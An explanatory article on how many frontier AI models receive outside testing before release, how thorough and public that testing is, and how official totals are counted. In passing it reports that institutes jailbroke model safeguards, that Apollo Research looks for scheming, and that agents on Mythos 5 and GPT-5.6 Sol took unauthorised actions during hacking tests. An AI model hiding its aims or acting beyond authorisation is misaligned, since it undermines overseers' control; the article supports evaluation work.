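# Measuring how many AI models are tested before release, how thoroughly, and how openly

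## What is a pre-deployment evaluation, and what can be measured about it?

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of an AI model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards, done before the model is released to the public. The model's developer is the company or other body that trains and releases it. Safeguards are the training and filters that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Governments care mostly about tests of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Testers commonly want to know whether a model can help with chemical or biological weapons or break into computer systems, and how well it can carry out long chains of actions without a human watching.

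A pre-deployment evaluation records what one version of a model did on certain tasks, with as much effort as the testers had time to make. Someone with a better prompt or better software tools may get more out of the same model a month later. The evaluation therefore falls well short of a safety certificate. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that runs many of these tests, said the science was too young to support one.

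### One evaluation from start to finish

Anthropic, a US developer, released an upgraded version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model on 22 October 2024. The model is long obsolete, but the steps of its evaluation are easy to follow because the American and British government institutes both tested it before release and published an account of the tests.

The developer first gives the tester a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved during training. This checkpoint may differ from the version that the public later uses, in which case the results are only indirect evidence about the released product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 specifies that its results come from the final "snapshots" unless it notes otherwise. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* states that the two institutes had access to the upgraded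 Sonnet for a limited period before release. NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the US Department of Commerce that houses the American institute.

Staff at the two institutes then ran separate tests on biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the safeguards. Some tests were question sets, usually graded by another model. In others the model worked as an agent, which means it received a goal and some software tools and took steps until it succeeded or reached the step limit. Scientists also watched the model work in their own fields. Machine-learning specialists did the red teaming, which here meant writing jailbreaks (inputs that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse).

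A raw score is hard to interpret on its own, so the testers ran three other models for comparison. The upgraded Sonnet solved 13 of 40 public hacking challenges (32.5%), and the best of the others solved 14 (35%). The British institute used a different set of 47 challenges, on which the upgraded Sonnet scored higher, solving 36% of the "apprentice" level tasks against 29%. NIST warned that small gaps like these may fall within the margin of error. The safeguard results were clearer, since both institutes got past the built-in protections most of the time.

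How thoroughly testers examine a model can depend on what they find first. The AI Security Institute has described a pilot scheme that starts with a few days of automated tests. Worrying results lead to one to two weeks of more manual probing, and a large jump in ability leads to several weeks of testing with full expert red teams. That last stage can include trials that compare how well people do a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as internet search.

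Next, the developer receives the findings. Anthropic received them before it released the upgraded Sonnet. A developer that learns of a successful attack before release can still strengthen the safeguard that failed.

After testing, the developer releases the model, usually with a system card that describes the model and the tests done on it. Some developers call this a model card. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* supplemented an existing card and named both institutes and a third outside tester, METR. The institutes published their own account on 19 November, four weeks after the release, but the British institute chose not to publish its findings on biology at that time. System cards have since become much longer, and the one for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages.

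### Who does the testing

Developers' own staff do most pre-deployment evaluation. Anthropic states that it ran the majority of the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 evaluations in-house. It also pays crowd workers through data-work platforms to do safety evaluation and adversarial testing. OpenAI describes a mix of internal and external jailbreak testing in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*.

An outside tester is any government institute, non-profit, firm or academic group that tests a model it did not develop. Government institutes can draw on national security expertise, some of it secret, that companies lack. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, has its own sets of tasks for measuring whether a model can do AI research by itself. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model hides its aims from the people in charge of it. Scale AI, a commercial firm, builds tests for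 companies and governments. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes one that Scale made with the American institute, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm.

Outside testers do quite different jobs under the same label. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are large AI developers, sorts the work by function in its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025):

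- Confirmation means checking the developer's own evaluation, by re-running its tests or by reviewing its methods and reasoning.
- Robustness work applies the outsider's own methods, including deliberate attacks on the safeguards.
- Supplementation lends the developer specialist knowledge or extra hands.

A reader who learns that "a third party assessed the model" should ask what the third party did, because a confirmatory review can consist entirely of reading documents, which will not uncover a jailbreak.

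Nearly all of this depends on the developer's consent. Companies can limit independent evaluation firms' access and stop using them, as the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) points out. Governments that rely on voluntary agreements are in a similar position. In September 2026, the British institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release, although it had tested the previous model, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

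### Why a developer may hand over a model without its safeguards

Developers "frequently" give the American institute models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Anthropic calls a version with no safeguards, which will answer dangerous questions, "helpful-only".

Testers want a version without safeguards mainly because refusals hide what a model can do. Suppose a model could correctly answer 80 out of 100 questions about dangerous pathogens, but refuses 70 of the 100. A tester working with the guarded version can record at most 30 correct answers, which understates the model's knowledge by at least 50 points. That knowledge matters even if the refusals hold on the day of the test, because somebody may find a jailbreak after release, as the 2024 results suggest. Testers can try to break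 the safeguards themselves, and the AI Security Institute lists this among its methods for measuring capabilities, but it takes days that a tester on a short deadline would rather spend on the measurements.

Testing how well a model resists attack requires the safeguards that real users will meet. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar distinction, saying that a version with limited safety training may help testers find underlying abilities, while adversarial testing calls for representative safeguards. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, both from 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic tested Mythos to learn what the model could do and Fable to learn what the general public would experience. A test of one kind of version can't replace a test of the other, so a good evaluation report states which version the testers had.

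Giving outside testers a model without safeguards is risky because anyone could use it if it leaked. The Forum therefore asks testers for security guarantees before they receive the model.

### Where the practice came from

Government testing dates from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that until then only the companies that made new AI models had tested them for safety. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union, together with ten AI companies and divisions, backed the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement under which governments would ensure that outsiders evaluated frontier models before and after deployment. China signed the summit's general declaration on AI risk but is not listed as a participant in the testing statement.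 Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit.

Four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had not yet done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu.ai, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024). They promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". They also promised public transparency, with wide exceptions for cases where it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. The governments said in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward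 International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) that they wanted an international network to advance the science of AI safety.

The American institute grew out of an executive order that President Biden issued in 2023. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute made its first agreements with developers on 29 August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum giving it access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026.

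Both institutes have changed their names. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 and kept the abbreviation AISI. The American body began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced in June 2025 that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had a third name, shown on its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. This is probably because an executive order of late September 2026 directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The new term covers the same technologies as before, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new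 ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Figures attributed to CAISI and CAISSI therefore concern the same organisation.

### Coverage, comprehensiveness and openness

An evaluation regime is the set of rules or agreements under which testing happens, such as a voluntary agreement with a government or a legal duty. Regimes can be compared on three measures.

Coverage is the share of a defined set of models that somebody tested before release:

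coverage = models in the set tested before release ÷ all models in the set

Calculating the share of frontier models tested before release requires the number tested and the total number of frontier models. Officials publish totals of evaluations (NIST's stood at more than 40 in May 2026), but these may differ from the number of models tested. The total number of frontier models is harder to establish because each law or institute defines them differently. The Seoul text includes models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The AI Security Institute has concentrated on systems that it expects to equal or beat the state of the art, using the computing power used in training as a rough guide, and it concedes that this could miss other risky systems. The share also depends on whose tests count, and it can be far lower when only outside testers are counted than when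 developers are included.

Comprehensiveness is how thorough a test was. It depends on which risks the testers examined, what access and information they received, how much time they had, and which version of the model they tested. These have no common unit, so a short profile is less misleading than a single score. The upgraded Sonnet's profile would show four areas of testing but a tight schedule, and NIST called the findings preliminary because it had limited time and resources.

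Openness is how much information about a test's existence, method and results is available, to whom, and how soon. A tester can disclose some of this information but not the rest. For instance, NIST has disclosed that its evaluations included advanced models that remain unreleased, without naming the models or giving results. A tester may also share different amounts with the developer, other governments and the public.

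Coverage can be high even when comprehensiveness and openness are very low. Suppose developers in some country release ten frontier models in a year and the national institute tests nine of them beforehand, so coverage is 90%. Each test lasts two days and consists of one automated set of hacking tasks, run on a checkpoint from a month before release with all the safeguards on. The institute gives each developer its score, but tells the public only once a year, and only that it tested nine models. Comprehensiveness is then very low and openness is close to zero. A minister could still truthfully announce that nine in ten frontier models underwent government testing before release, and the public would have no way to find out how little each test involved.

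## How many models have been tested, and what do the official totals count?

The American and British governments have each published a running total for their own institute. The American total counts evaluations and the British total counts models, so adding them together or ranking the institutes by them would be a mistake. Calculating coverage requires the number of models an institute tested before release, which neither total provides.

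### The American total

On 5 May 2026, NIST announced that CAISI had "completed more than 40 such evaluations". "Such" refers to an earlier sentence about tests before public release, assessments after release and "other research", so the total combines all three. NIST did not say how many were pre-deployment evaluations. It also did not give dates, name the models or say how many evaluations concerned the same model, so CAISI could have tested 40 models once each or ten models four times each.

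The figure tends to sound more definite when others repeat it. Tom's Hardware reported more than 40 "model assessments", which many readers will take to mean 40 models. NIST also said only that CAISI had completed the evaluations, not that it had published them, and the two are easy to confuse.

CAISI has published far fewer than 40. Leaving out guidance documents and research on testing methods, NIST's website carried at least seven evaluations of particular models by August 2026. Two were pre-deployment evaluations, both joint with the British institute, and one of those was the 2024 test of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other five concerned Chinese models that the public could already use:

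- Three DeepSeek models, on which NIST published a report in September 2025.
- Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released on 6 November 2025. CAISI found it only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model.
- DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI evaluated in April 2026.
- GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) bears the date 8 July.
- Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. CAISI (2026) and the British institute published a joint assessment a week later.

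CAISI did not need a developer's consent for most of this work. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI downloaded both from a public website and ran them on rented servers.

The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports came out after NIST announced its total of "more than 40". Five known reports came out before then, or about one in eight of the total, assuming that it includes work from before the institute changed its name in 2025. Only two of the five were pre-deployment evaluations, or about one in twenty of the total. NIST does not appear to have updated the total since May, and the Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

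Even the figure of seven depends on counting each report as one evaluation. The 2025 DeepSeek report compared the three DeepSeek models with four American ones, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. The GLM-5.2 report has capability scores for five models. These two reports alone contain results for twelve models, seven of them American ones that CAISI ran for comparison.

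### The British total

The British figure comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), in which the institute wrote that it had done extensive research on "more than 30 frontier systems" over two years. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) confirms that the institute tests models both before and after deployment, but it does not give the number tested at each stage.

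Some of the tests must have come after release, because the Trends Report covers models released between 2022 and October 2025, and AISI only began testing in November 2023. AISI included the older models to show a trend. On its open-ended biology questions, models from 2022 scored below people with PhDs, and models from 2025 scored well above them. Testing the older models for this purpose does not add to pre-deployment coverage. AISI also tested some open-source models. It did not set out to compare specific models or developers, so the report is little help in identifying the 30 models.

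Totals that officials have given at other times ought to show how fast the number is growing. Officials reported 16 models after the institute's first year, according to MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*. Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, later put the total at "over 30 models" in a written answer to Parliament on 28 October 2025 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Narayan used the same words six months later in another answer, also called *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

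Testing may still have continued. The total rose from 16 models to at least 31 in about a year, or roughly 15 models a year. At that pace, it would have reached about 38 by April 2026, and "over 30" would still have been true. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a longer statement to Parliament in September, Narayan (2026) described the institute's work without giving a total.

The government has also declined to say which models the number includes. In January 2026, it was asked in a parliamentary question whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had with Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. In the reply, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) cited commercial and security sensitivities and refused to give "a running commentary".

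Ministers do sometimes name a model that is being tested. In October 2026 Narayan said the institute was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The announcement came weeks after reports that the White House had asked American companies to keep new models from British testers. Officials probably name a model when they have a reason to, so the named models may not be typical of those tested.

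### One model or eighteen tests

The choice of unit can change a total more than the amount of testing does. Suppose a developer gives two institutes three checkpoints of one new model. Each institute tests every checkpoint in three risk areas: biology, hacking and the ability to act without supervision. Someone describing this work could truthfully use any of these numbers:

| What is counted | Total |
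|---|---|
| Models | 1 |
| Evaluations, one per institute | 2 |
| Checkpoints | 3 |
| Evaluations, one per institute and checkpoint | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Tests, one per institute, checkpoint and risk area | 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 |

Whether a report counts evaluations or models can even reverse a trend. For example, an institute might test six models once each in its first year, then get access to only two in its second year and test each at five checkpoints. Its evaluations would rise from six to ten while the number of models tested fell from six to two. A government that reports evaluations would announce growth of two-thirds.

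Real cases are also hard to count. On 1 December 2026, the British institute published results for three OpenAI models that had tried to break into a simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. This could count as one evaluation or three, or several more if each run is counted. The Kimi K3 assessment could be counted twice, because the American and British institutes could each include it in their totals.

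A large number of models may also involve fairly little testing of each. FedScoop reported in October 2026 that Scale AI had run roughly 30 models on a single set of chemistry questions it developed with the American centre. The British institute reported testing a similar number in its first two years, but its work included hacking, biology, safeguards and several other areas.

Coverage should be counted in models, because the total to be covered is also a number of models. The number of evaluations better reflects an institute's workload, and an institute that wants more staff has good reason to report it. Publishing both counts, with the names of the models tested, would remove most of the confusion.

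### Rules against double counting

Counting models requires some decisions about when two names refer to the same one. The following rules are workable, though a careful person could choose differently on some of them:

- Versions that differ only in their safeguards count once. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are therefore one model.
- Different sizes count separately if the developer releases them under separate names, as OpenAI did with GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. A small model's results reveal little about what the large one can do.
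- An update with a new version number counts as a new model.
- Checkpoints count towards the release they led to.
- A model counts once, however many outside testers examined it. The names of the testers go in a separate column.
- Models that a tester ran only for comparison do not count.

The rule that counts each update as a separate model is the most debatable, because a developer can give a trivial change a new version number. But merging updates would cause a worse error. Anthropic gave the British institute Mythos 5 but not Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. If both counted as "Mythos", the institute would get credit for testing a model it never received.

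Applying the rule takes care because people often use model names loosely. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a minister telling the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute had tested "Mythos and Fable" before launch, without giving version numbers. The question had been about "Fable 5 and Mythos". ITPro dates the launch of Mythos 5 to April, while CAISI's GLM-5.2 report has scores for a model called "Mythos Preview". A counter who wrongly treats two of these names as one model, or counts one model twice, will be off by one.

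Any count also needs a rule for when a model counts as released. The simplest is to use the day its first outside customers can use it, even if the developer restricts who they are. The joint assessment of Kimi K3, for example, appeared on 23 July 2026. Moonshot had launched the model on 16 July and planned to make it available for download by 27 July. Under the simplest rule, this was a test after release, but someone who worries mainly about downloads, which a developer can't take back, could reasonably call it a test before release.

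Testing special versions can also make it harder to tell whether a model was tested before release. In August 2026 the British institute disclosed that agents running on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorised actions during its hacking tests. Narayan told The Indian Express that the public could not get the versions the institute had tested. If a model is already on the market, though, a test of a special version still takes place after release.

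Finally, a tester, developer or government must have stated that a test took place. An agreement to give access or a plan to test is not enough. A statement that testing is under way, such as the one on Gemini 4 Argon, does not show whether the testers will finish before the release.

### A count from public records

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them and did the other three, all on Chinese models, without any company's involvement. Four of the 15 reports have two model names in their titles, such as "OpenAI o3 and o4-mini", so the list covers at least 19 models if each version counts separately.

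METR's list gives the dates of its reports but not of its tests, and a report can appear long after the test. Its report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 appeared on 31 January 2025, three months after Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet and named METR as one of its outside testers. The report's date would therefore wrongly suggest that METR tested Sonnet after its release. A developer's involvement doesn't show that a test took place before release either, since developers can also help with tests afterward. METR separately lists its reviews of developers' risk assessments, which don't belong in a count of model tests.

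Only two of METR's evaluation reports date from 2026, so a count for that year needs other sources. The table below applies the rules to seven models that Anthropic and OpenAI launched between spring and late September 2026. It covers a sample of the two companies' releases and treats Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as one model, by analogy with the 5.1 pair.

| Model | Outside tester on the public record | Tested before release? |
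|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | British institute | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR, British institute | Unclear |
| Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | US organisations had access | Probably |
| GPT-6 Astra | British institute | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | METR | Yes |
| GPT-6 Sol | None confirmed | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Luna | None confirmed | Unknown |

Three of the seven clearly qualify. The evidence for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 is the minister's statement to the Lords, supported by ITPro's report. The evidence for GPT-6 Astra is a letter to a parliamentary committee from Henry de Zoete, the British institute's director, which ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes. The case for Opus 5.5 is an inference from the date of METR's report, 22 September. Anthropic launched the model that day, so METR must have had it earlier.

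Mythos 5.1 narrowly fails to meet the rule on evidence. ITPro reported that Anthropic gave some American organisations access, but access alone does not satisfy the rule. METR did evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol and published a report on 26 June, but its list doesn't show whether the work came before the launch.

GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are the hardest to classify. Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their new models with the British institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". If that is right, American officials probably tested both models and Opus 5.5. But neither company had responded to ITPro's request for confirmation by publication, and an official's description of a policy is weaker evidence than a statement that a particular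 test took place.

The public record is therefore consistent with any number from three to seven. Most of that uncertainty comes from missing information about US government testing, and NIST could remove much of it by publishing a one-line statement for each model.

A fuller count would add the outside testers that developers name in their system cards. METR refers readers to these cards for more discussion of its own work. Adding these testers could move some models from "unclear" to "yes", but developers decide which testers to name, so a card that names none is weak evidence that there were none. The British government's silence about a model is also weak evidence that it didn't test the model, given its policy on naming models.

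A count based on a list of releases would miss some tests even if every developer named every tester, because it leaves out models that developers keep to themselves or haven't yet launched. NIST includes tests of unreleased models in its total, so even a perfect count of tested releases wouldn't match the official figure.

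## What share of frontier models is tested before release?

Nine leading AI companies each had a flagship model on the market in mid-2026. Based on the companies' disclosures, outsiders tested between four (44%) and eight (89%) of the nine models before release. The range is wide because four companies did not disclose whether outsiders had tested their models. Other ways of choosing the models give very different shares.

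Coverage is the number of models tested before release divided by the number of released models in the set. Both counts must use the same rule for what counts as one model. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a large public database of AI models, treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), because R1 is V3 with further training. Counting them as two tested models but one released model would give a coverage of 200% for this pair.

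### Drawing the line by training compute

Laws most often define frontier models by training compute, according to Third Way, a US think tank. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A developer can estimate it before anyone has tested the model.

The European Commission sets the threshold for a general-purpose model at 10^23 FLOP, provided the model can generate language, images or video. The EU's AI Act presumes that models above 10^25 FLOP have "high impact capabilities" (quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, 2026). California's SB 53 applies from 10^26 FLOP and counts the compute used for later fine-tuning (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). President Biden's 2023 executive order also required reporting from 10^26 FLOP, but *Beyond Training* (2026)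 lists the order as revoked.

By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated at 10^25 FLOP or more. It put only two above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and marked the Opus estimate as speculative. Epoch projected in 2025 that about 30 models would have passed 10^26 by the start of 2027, or about ten in its conservative scenario. Brookings has written that no current model reaches 10^26, which would leave California's set empty and its coverage undefined, but Epoch's projections make that hard to believe now.

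People can disagree about this because developers often don't disclose how much compute they used. When it can, Epoch estimates compute from hardware and training time, or from the size of the model and its training data. Otherwise it may infer compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tested it on models with known compute. Epoch labels only nine of the 33 estimates "high-precision". Another 22 models probably used less than 10^25 FLOP, but Epoch couldn't rule out that they used more. Regulators also have to trust developers for much of this information. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify reported compute or confirm that developers have disclosed every relevant training run.

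Changing which models are counted can alter the share tested more than a large change in testing would. Suppose that by mid-2025 outsiders had tested 20 models before release, all of them among Epoch's 33. The larger sets in the table use Epoch's counts from May 2025, when it knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP and considered 156 of them notable.

| Set of models | Size | Share tested |
|---|---|---|
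| Estimated at 10^25 FLOP or more | 33 | 61% |
| The same, plus the 22 uncertain ones | 55 | 36% |
| Notable models above 10^23 FLOP | 156 | 13% |
| All known models above 10^23 FLOP | at least 324 | at most 6% |

A fixed threshold also takes in a growing number of ordinary models as computing gets cheaper, so coverage can fall even as the number of models tested rises. If 10 models are above the threshold one year and outsiders test eight, coverage is 80%. If 60 are above it a few years later and outsiders test 24, coverage is 40%, even though they tested three times as many models.

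Training compute is only a rough guide to danger. Epoch's count of 33 models includes the video generators Sora and Veo, which few people would test for hacking skills. None of the regimes that *Beyond Training* compares counts the computing power a model uses while it answers, although a model can often do more when given longer to work on a problem.

### Drawing the line by capability

A set of models defined by what they can do is closer to what most people worry about. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This threshold rises as models improve, so a set based on it needn't grow every year the way a compute-based set does.

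Somebody has to test a model to find out whether it is capable enough to count as a frontier model, so untested models can be wrongly left out of the total. If ten new models are all capable enough, but outsiders test only six before release, counting only those six would give a share of 100% when the true share is 60%. Running the same public benchmarks on every model after release avoids this error, because membership of the set then doesn't depend on the tests being counted.

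A threshold based on capability can also cover small, specialised models. ESM3, a biology model, took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the EU's compute threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate it as posing systemic risk, because the AI Act allows designation on grounds other than compute. California's legislature acknowledged a similar gap in its own law, writing in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

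### Using a database or a list of flagships

Epoch AI's database is the obvious ready-made list of models. It held 3,545 on 13 June 2026, which is far too many for this purpose, but Epoch AI labels some of them notable. A model can qualify as notable if it set a performance record, is cited very often, has more than a million monthly users, was costly to train or is historically important.

The database also labels models as "frontier" if they were among the top ten by training compute when they came out, according to Epoch AI. An earlier Epoch AI definition used the top five. Suppose eight of a year's releases entered the top five and outsiders tested seven of them. Under the earlier definition, the share tested would be 88%. If another eight entered only the top ten and outsiders tested two of those, the share under the newer definition would be nine out of 16, or 56%.

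The share also depends on when it is calculated. Epoch usually adds prominent models within days or weeks, but obscure ones can take months. A share calculated in January for the previous year will probably fall as these are added, assuming that little-known models get less outside testing.

The easiest set of models to collect data on is one flagship per developer. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, uses this approach. The approach leaves out each company's other models and requires someone to choose which companies to include. For its 2026 edition, FLI chose companies based on a public leaderboard it checked on 11 April, signs of continued investment, and regional balance. It kept DeepSeek, which had no top-ten model at the time.

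A company may also disagree with an outside assessor about which model is its flagship. FLI listed Gemini 3.1 Pro for Google DeepMind, but the company told FLI that it considers 3.0 Pro its last "new" flagship for the purposes of its own safety framework.

### Models that stay inside the company

A formula that counts releases leaves out models used only by the developer's staff, as do most of the available sets of models. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and Epoch can't list a model that nobody has revealed.

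A developer that trains five models, releases two and has outsiders test both has 100% coverage, even if its staff use the other three every day and no outsider has examined them.

Staff may also use a model heavily before its release. OpenAI told FLI that outside testing of GPT-5.5 finished only after broad use inside the company. Meta said that outside testing of its Muse Spark model finished before broad internal use. Both models count as tested before release. A measure concerned with what a model might do on a developer's own computers should use the date of first broad internal use instead of the release date.

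### Eight flagships in late 2025

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the winter edition of its index on 2 December 2025 (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). The models in it are now old, but its table of outside testing is good to practise on because the eight companies gave such different amounts of information. The second column of results is from FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026.

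| Company | Late 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: testers named | Claude Opus 4.7: tester named |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: testers named | GPT-5.5: testers named |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tested, no names | Gemini 3.1 Pro: testers named |
| Meta | Llama 4: no information | Muse Spark: testers named |
| xAI | Grok-4: tested, no names | Grok 4.1: no information |
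| Z.ai | GLM-4.6: tester named | GLM 5: no testing commissioned |
| DeepSeek | R1: no information | V4: no information |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max: no information | Qwen 3.5 Max: no information |
| Mistral | Not in the index | Mistral Large 3: no information |

For late 2025, the share depends on how much evidence a counter demands:

- Anthropic and OpenAI named their outside testers, and the public could read at least a summary of the findings. That makes two out of eight, or 25%.
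- Z.ai also named a tester, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which is subordinate to a government ministry. Three out of eight is 37.5%.
- Google DeepMind and xAI declared that outsiders had tested their models but didn't identify them. Five out of eight is 62.5%.
- For Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, the Future of Life Institute recorded only "Not Mentioned". If all three had outside testing that nobody disclosed, the share is 100%.

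The share of flagships that came with outside findings is 25%, and the share that had outside testing is between 62.5% and 100%.

Even the 62.5% figure relies on what the companies told FLI, which says it can't independently verify their answers. The figure also counts Google, whose testers had a version called "Preview 05-06". If outside customers could already use that preview, the test came after release under a strict count, and the bottom of the range would drop to four out of eight, or 50%.

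### Nine flagships in mid-2026

Four of the nine companies in the 2026 index named outside testers, so the share that used them is at least 44% (4 of 9). Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside testing. The other four had nothing on record, so the share could be as high as 89% (8 of 9).

Among the eight companies FLI assessed both times, the number with a named outside tester rose from three to four in those months, while the number that declared any outside testing fell from five to four. This comparison excludes Mistral, which FLI had only just added. Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed more than before. xAI, which had declared testing in its earlier survey response, didn't return the new survey.

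Z.ai's "no" is ambiguous. FLI asked whether companies had "commissioned" independent organisations, and a government body could test a model without a commission. FLI's printed questionnaire also still listed the previous edition's models, including GLM-4.6, for which Z.ai had earlier named a tester. FLI filed the answer under GLM 5, which is probably what Z.ai meant. If Z.ai meant another model, GLM 5 should be counted as unknown and the upper bound returns to 100%.

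Counting developers' own tests would raise the lower bound to at least five out of nine, because xAI described some in-house tests of Grok 4.1's potentially dangerous abilities. The range is no narrower for newer models. For the seven Anthropic and OpenAI launches from spring to September 2026 that the previous section counted, the share could be anywhere from three out of seven (43%) to all seven.

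### Why "not reported" must stay apart from "not tested"

Every model in the set should go into one of three groups: tested, not tested and unknown. The bounds follow directly:

lower bound = tested ÷ all models in the set

upper bound = (tested + unknown) ÷ all models in the set

Counting companies that disclose nothing as not having tested their models gives only a lower bound on the share tested. Leaving those companies out is also misleading. In late 2025, it would have given a share of five out of five, even though three other companies had disclosed nothing.

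Some companies have reported testing only when asked. The late-2025 entries for xAI and Z.ai came from their answers to FLI's survey. Without the survey, both companies would have counted as unknown, and the lower bound would have been three out of eight instead of five.

A company's previous answer also can't be used to fill a gap, because the answer may change from one model to the next. xAI told the Future of Life Institute in a mid-2025 survey that it had commissioned no outside testing, then declared some for Grok-4, then disclosed nothing for Grok 4.1. Zhipu (now Z.ai) ticked "yes" in the same survey but explained that it intended to share its model with testers it preferred not to name. That "yes" should have counted as unknown because it described a plan, not a test that had taken place.

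The true share for mid-2026 is probably nearer 44% than 89%, because companies get credit for testing and so those that arrange it have a reason to mention it. This estimate rests on a judgement about motives, so anyone counting carefully would publish it alongside the bounds rather than in place of them.

The range gets wider when it is unclear which models belong in the set. In the earlier example, outsiders had tested 20 of the 33 models above the EU threshold, and another 22 might belong. Suppose nobody had tested the remaining 13 of the 33. If all 22 belong, coverage could be anywhere from 36% (20 ÷ 55), if nobody tested them, to 76% (42 ÷ 55), if outsiders tested them all.

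### Why a signed agreement doesn't count as a test

In May 2026, NIST, the American standards institute, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that "enable" it to evaluate models before release. NIST didn't say which models the companies would submit, or that they would submit all of them.

After an agreement is signed, the developer still has to hand over the particular model, and the institute has to decide to test it and finish before the release. Any of these steps can fail, as the slow start after the Bletchley summit showed. Counting access as testing would give too high a figure. METR, for example, got early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly, because it had limited capacity and was already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment.

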